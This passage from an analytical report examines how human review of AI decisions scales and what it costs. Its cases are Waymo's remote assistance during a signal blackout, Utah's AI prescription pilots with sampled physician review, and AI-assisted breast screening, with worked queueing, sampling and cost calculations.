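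An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every two hours, at unrelated times. That makes 400 requests an hour. If each takes one minute to answer, ten people can handle 600 an hour, and waits are short. Then the traffic lights fail. Each car reaches a dark signal every five minutes and requests confirmation at one in ten of them, which adds 960 requests an hour and brings the total to 1,360. The backlog grows by 760 an hour, so after 15 minutes about 190 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait about 19 minutes. Growth then slows a little, but only because waiting cars don't make new requests.

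Average demand is a poor guide to this risk. Suppose a hospital's router normally defers 50 of 1,000 cases a day. If the cases are independent, it will rarely defer more than 70. If a faulty scanner upgrade makes the router defer 500 cases on one day in 50, the long-run average rises only to 59, but on those days the staff have ten times as many cases to review as usual.

The cost rule assumes that every query does the same amount of harm, which is false in a surge. One car waiting half a minute does almost no harm, but many cars waiting much longer can block an ambulance, so waiting is no longer the safe choice.

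Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether that is enough. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that when a US senator questioned seven driverless-car companies, none disclosed how often remote staff step in. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, Waymo representatives describe improved staffing for major incidents but do not say how many additional staff this involves.

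Waymo has made two technical changes that could be useful elsewhere. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, so the number of queries helps staff detect a shift in the inputs. Staff can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives every car there the same context. This reduces the number of requests, because a single human answer can settle most of the queries that share a cause.

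The second change also means that fewer crossings get a human check. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. How much the reduction matters depends on how often staff stopped a mistake. Neither of Waymo's accounts of the outage reports how often staff disagreed with the car.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

Random review doesn't depend on a system to flag cases, and its workload is predictable. Utah is testing it on prescriptions. In the Nolla Health pilot, which runs until October 2027, adults with acne send facial images and answer questions, and an AI system chooses among preapproved topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes without prior approval, and a physician reviews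 its decisions daily. In the third stage, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state temporarily relaxes specific rules but does not endorse the product. The company must monitor the system, and its terms of service can't exclude liability for harm from the system's outputs.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the suspension of an earlier pilot in the state, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Officials declined in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of the pilot's first stage, but it does little to justify the last, in which physicians check only a random sample.

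By the 3/*n* rule, 600 reviews without an error in Nolla's first two stages would put the error rate below 0.5%. Physicians are unlikely to agree with every recommendation, though. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so physicians might disagree with up to four of the first 100 and 20 of the next 500. Many disagreements may be harmless differences of opinion. Physicians who see the system's choice first may also agree with it too readily because of automation bias.

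These stages could easily miss a rare but serious failure. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 55% chance that the first 600 patients will include no such case.

In the third stage, the time it takes to find an error depends heavily on the size of the sample. If a physician checks *w* random prescriptions a week and a share *e* of all prescriptions is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a given week is 1 − (1 − *e*)ʷ. The average number of weeks until the physician finds an error is one divided by that chance.

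| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | Average wait, 10 checked a week | Average wait, 50 checked a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 weeks | 1 week |
| 1% | 10 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 0.1% | 100 weeks | 20 weeks |

A weekly sample would therefore reveal a general breakdown quickly, but with ten checks a week it would probably not reveal the rarest failure before the one-year pilot ended. It could also take several weeks to be fairly sure of a moderate deterioration. If physicians normally disagree with 4% of prescriptions and that rate doubles, the expected number of disagreements in a sample of 50 rises from two to four, but even at the normal rate, chance would produce four or more in about one week in seven.

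A fixed sample also becomes less protective as a service grows. Fifty checks are 10% of 500 prescriptions but 1% of 5,000. Doctronic's pilot samples a percentage instead. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% of the rest, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore. With a 10% sample, an average of ten wrong prescriptions go out by the time a reviewer sees the first one, whatever the error rate. With a 1% sample, the average is 100.

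Failures confined to a small group are also easy to miss. Suppose a phone update changes how the camera processes skin tones, and the system then chooses the wrong treatment for a fifth of the patients with that phone. If 5% of all patients have that phone, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. Reviewing a minimum number of cases for each type of phone, and extra cases after each software update, would expose the problem sooner.

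Even a large sample would miss some failures. The reviewing physician may see only the photographs and answers that the system received, so she can't correct for a fact the patient left out. She also reviews the prescription before anyone knows whether the treatment worked. And the sample includes only prescriptions the system issued, so it leaves out patients the system wrongly turned away. A physician would have to review a random sample of refusals too to find those patients.

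## Studies of reading time and cost

A larger weekly sample would reveal errors in Utah's prescriptions sooner, but every check takes a physician's time. The cost rule for a single case assumed the price of such a query was known. Most of the evidence on that price comes from breast screening, where the reading is often the cheapest part of a query.

### What a query costs

Feedback on a prediction takes an expert's time. In Norway, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, analysed about 438,000 of these readings from 2024 and found a median time of 25 seconds and a mean of 41. They excluded the 0.6% of readings that lasted more than ten minutes, assuming the radiologist had been interrupted or had forgotten to log out. With those readings included, the mean was 48 seconds.

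Cases usually wait much longer for a reading than the reading itself takes. At the London sites where Kelly and colleagues ran Google's model, the median time from screening to the first human reading was 2.08 days, compared with 17.7 minutes for the model's reading. A two-day delay matters little in screening, but a delay of minutes was too long for Waymo's cars.

False alarms take more expert time than the readings that raise them. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each woman recalled, based on schedules at Norwegian centres. For each consensus discussion, they allow a deliberately generous 12.5 minutes of radiologist time, or five minutes for an average of 2.5 radiologists.

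A service also has to keep radiologists who can give feedback on the AI's predictions. In Norway, 95 radiologists share the work of reading screening exams, which adds up to only 6.5 full-time years. Halving that work would free about a fifth of one position at the average centre, which would still need its radiologists to assess recalled women and patients with symptoms.

### Cost per error caught

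The cost per error caught is the total cost of the reviews divided by the number of errors that reviewers find and correct. If each review costs *c*, a share *e* of the reviewed answers is wrong, and reviewers correct a share *d* of those, the cost per error caught is *c*/(*e* × *d*).

Suppose a review costs 5 and the reviewer corrects 90% of the errors she sees. If 10% of the answers are wrong, each correction costs about 56. If 1% are wrong, it costs about 556, and if 0.1% are wrong, about 5,556. If an uncorrected error costs 100, reviewing answers to catch errors is worthwhile only at the 10% error rate. A random audit will have a high cost per correction, but its main purpose is to estimate the error rate.

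The measure is also a poor warning sign of trouble. In the hypothetical hospital with the new scanner, it would have risen only from 4 to 4.4 reviews per error caught.

PRAIM and GEMINI provide rough estimates of reading time in real screening. For PRAIM, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a median reading time of 99 seconds for images with an alert. In GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues timed the extra reviews of women whom only the model had flagged for recall. They found that 63% of these reviews took at most 30 seconds and about 90% took at most a minute. Longer reviews led to recall more often, with the rate rising from 0.8% for reviews under 30 seconds to 31% for those over two minutes.

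The table combines these times with the Norwegian allowances for consensus discussions and recalls.

| Radiologist time per extra cancer found (calculated) | PRAIM alerts | GEMINI extra reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews per cancer | 11 | 122 |
| Time for those reviews | 18 minutes | 2–3 hours |
| Consensus discussions | 1.1 hours | included above |
| Assessment of recalled women | 2.7 hours | 5 hours |
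| Total | about 4 hours | 7–8 hours |

The PRAIM column uses the median as if it were the mean, which probably makes the reading time too low. The GEMINI column uses the midpoint of each time band and counts two or three panel members. Both totals still compare well with ordinary Norwegian screening, which takes about 13 hours of radiologist time per cancer under the same allowances. In both studies, recalls took more time than the reviews that led to them.

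### Why fewer readings save less time than expected

The cases that models remove from human review tend to be quick to read. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for images tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for images with neither a tag nor an alert. The means were 39 seconds for tagged images and 67 seconds for all others. In the AI group, 59.4% of the images had the tag, but leaving them unread would save only about 46% of the reading time. The tag itself may have made radiologists faster, and PRAIM could not measure reading times in the control group.

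A model can also create slow work. Kelly and colleagues calculated what would happen if their model replaced the second reader in British screening. They counted one arbitration reading as five ordinary ones, because an earlier study had measured 132 seconds for the first and 25 for the second. The workload, in ordinary readings, would be:

- with two human readers, 249,916 + 5 × 7,740 = 288,616
- with one reader and the model, 133,943 + 5 × 12,408 = 195,983

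Readings before arbitration fall by 46.4%, but total reading time falls by only 32.1%.

The number of arbitrations depends on local rules. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had 22 readers arbitrate cases from two London centres. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that discusses only disagreements and by 22% at the one that discusses every proposed recall. Using the same five-to-one assumption, Warren and colleagues report that reading time fell by 36% and 44%, but the counts in their paper give savings of 33% and 34%, or about 31% at each centre after including the images the model could not process.

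Even a large cut in reading time may only slightly reduce radiologists' total workload. If a model replaced one of the two radiologists who read each screening exam in Norway, screen reading would fall from 6.5 to 3.3 full-time years. This reduction equals only about a fifth of the work that screening creates, because consensus discussions and recalls remain, and 4.5% of the radiologists' total workload.

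Extra recalls could easily use up that time. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute per reading, so dropping the second reader saves one minute per woman. Each recall takes 60 minutes, so one extra recall for every 60 women cancels the saving. That would raise the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%. With the measured mean of 41 seconds per reading, a rise to about 4.3% would cancel it.

### What the economic evaluations assume

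An early evaluation found that partial automation was cheaper than full automation. *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of screening 39,006 people with diabetes in Singapore for eye disease. Human grading cost $77 per patient per year, and a fully automated system would have cost $66. A system in which people checked only the cases the model flagged would have cost $62.

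The human check paid for itself by preventing false alarms. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* assumed a specificity of 81.8% for full automation and 99.6% for partial automation. Of 1,000 healthy patients, full automation would wrongly refer 182 and partial automation 4. The model is now old, and a more specific one could make full automation the cheaper option.

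In breast screening, most evaluations simulate women's lives and estimate both costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by health. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 women screened from age 40 to 74. Two radiologists read the 30% of images with the highest AI scores, and one read the rest. Avoiding 11,810 readings saved €20,703, but the software licence cost €20,840. The simulated programme still saved €59,320 overall because the researchers assumed that AI would catch cancers at earlier stages, which cost less to treat.

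That assumption looks too optimistic. Lyth and colleagues treated every extra cancer found at screening as one fewer interval cancer, which roughly halved the interval cancer rate. MASAI later found a rate only 12% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the benefit of earlier detection, the Swedish programme would roughly break even.

In *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, Hill and Roadevin (2026) found larger savings for the UK, using accuracy figures from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial. Over a lifetime, replacing one reader with AI saved £31 per woman invited, replacing both saved £160, and adding AI to two readers cost £73 more. The health gains were tiny. Replacing one reader gained 0.00019 QALYs, or less than two hours in full health.

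These savings depend heavily on the assumed staff cost of £25.11 per reading, which includes an allowance for arbitration. *Cost-Effectiveness and Pricing of AI Technology for Reading Mammograms*, a conference abstract from a consultancy (Wild, Yi and colleagues), assumes £4.83 for the same screening programme. At that price, a human reading would cost less than the £5.91 that Hill and Roadevin allow for the AI.

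Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, also found that one reader with AI saved money. But AI alone cost SGD 1.35 million more than double reading for 10,000 women, the opposite of the UK result. The study assumed a specificity of 89.3% for AI alone and 95.4% for double reading, and false positives rose from 1,761 with double reading to 4,097 with AI alone.

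| One reader plus AI | Cost of one human reading | Cost of AI per screen | Change in total cost per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (Lyth and colleagues; two readers for 30%) | €2.70 | €1.90 | −€59 |
| UK (Hill and Roadevin) | £25.11 | £5.91 | −£31 |
| England (Wild and colleagues) | £4.83 | £4.72 | −£8 |
| Singapore (Goh and colleagues) | SGD 17.50 | SGD 5 | −SGD 32 |

If AI replaces nobody, better health alone has to justify its price. Andersen, Kunst and Richman modelled the addition of AI to American screening with tomosynthesis in *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*. In their model, AI prevented 49 false positives per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening, but each QALY gained cost $303,279, about three times the limit they used for good value.

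### Who pays for software, monitoring and recalls

In the Swedish analysis, the hospital pays for the software under a contract. Hill and Roadevin also include a health service cost of £3.89 per screen for computing infrastructure, governance and staff oversight, nearly twice the £2.02 licence. Lyth and colleagues include only the licence, and Goh and colleagues only a service fee, so both analyses may understate the cost of running a model safely.

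A public health service usually pays for extra recalls too. Lyth and colleagues price a recall at €371, the same as 137 readings. At their prices, AITIC's strategy would save about €3,430 in readings per 1,000 women, but the licence would cost €1,900 and the seven extra recalls about €2,600. The net cost would be roughly €1,070. A service might be willing to pay that to find one extra cancer, but it should not expect the strategy to save money on screening.

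If one organisation pays for reading and another for follow-up, the one paying for reading can save money by using a model that sends more women to follow-up. False alarms also cause the women anxiety and take them away from work.

### Whether the savings survive a shift

No economic study appears to have measured how savings change when a shift doubles the query rate or forces a recalibration. Hill and Roadevin say they did not model changes in AI performance over time. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 review of AI in gastroenterology, reports that economic models frequently assume constant performance and often omit software maintenance and staff training. Goh and colleagues came closest by varying specificity by up to 10% in either direction, which was enough to turn their AI-assisted strategy from a saving into an added cost.

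The published prices allow a rough test. Suppose one radiologist reads every image and the router sends some to a second radiologist. The table shows how much the service saves per woman on readings after paying for the AI, leaving out arbitration and recalls.

| Share of images with a second reader | Swedish prices | Hill and Roadevin's UK prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €0.53 | £16.69 |
| 20% (doubled) | €0.26 | £14.18 |
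| 30% | −€0.01 | £11.67 |
| 60% (doubled) | −€0.82 | £4.13 |

When readings are expensive, savings remain even if the query rate doubles. At Swedish prices, a rule like MASAI's halves the savings, and the 30% rule turns them into a clear loss.

Arbitration is more sensitive. If a shift doubled the arbitration readings in Kelly and colleagues' calculation, the time saved would fall from 32% to 11%, and it would disappear at 2.5 times the expected number. A doubling is plausible, since the model's recall rate nearly doubled when it first ran at the London sites. A problem lasting about two weeks, as the London one did, would barely affect a year's average but could still overwhelm the arbitrators.

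If a shift in the data lowered the model's scores, the service would miss more cancers, but its accounts would look better because it would pay for fewer second readings.

The cost of recalibration is also unknown. At Swedish prices and with 10% of images going to a second reader, a centre that screens 15,000 women a year would save about €8,000 annually, enough to pay for roughly 100 hours of a radiologist's time. If the centre had to return to full double reading during recalibration while still paying the licence fee, the year's saving would be gone after about 11 weeks at Swedish prices, or about 38 weeks at Hill and Roadevin's prices.
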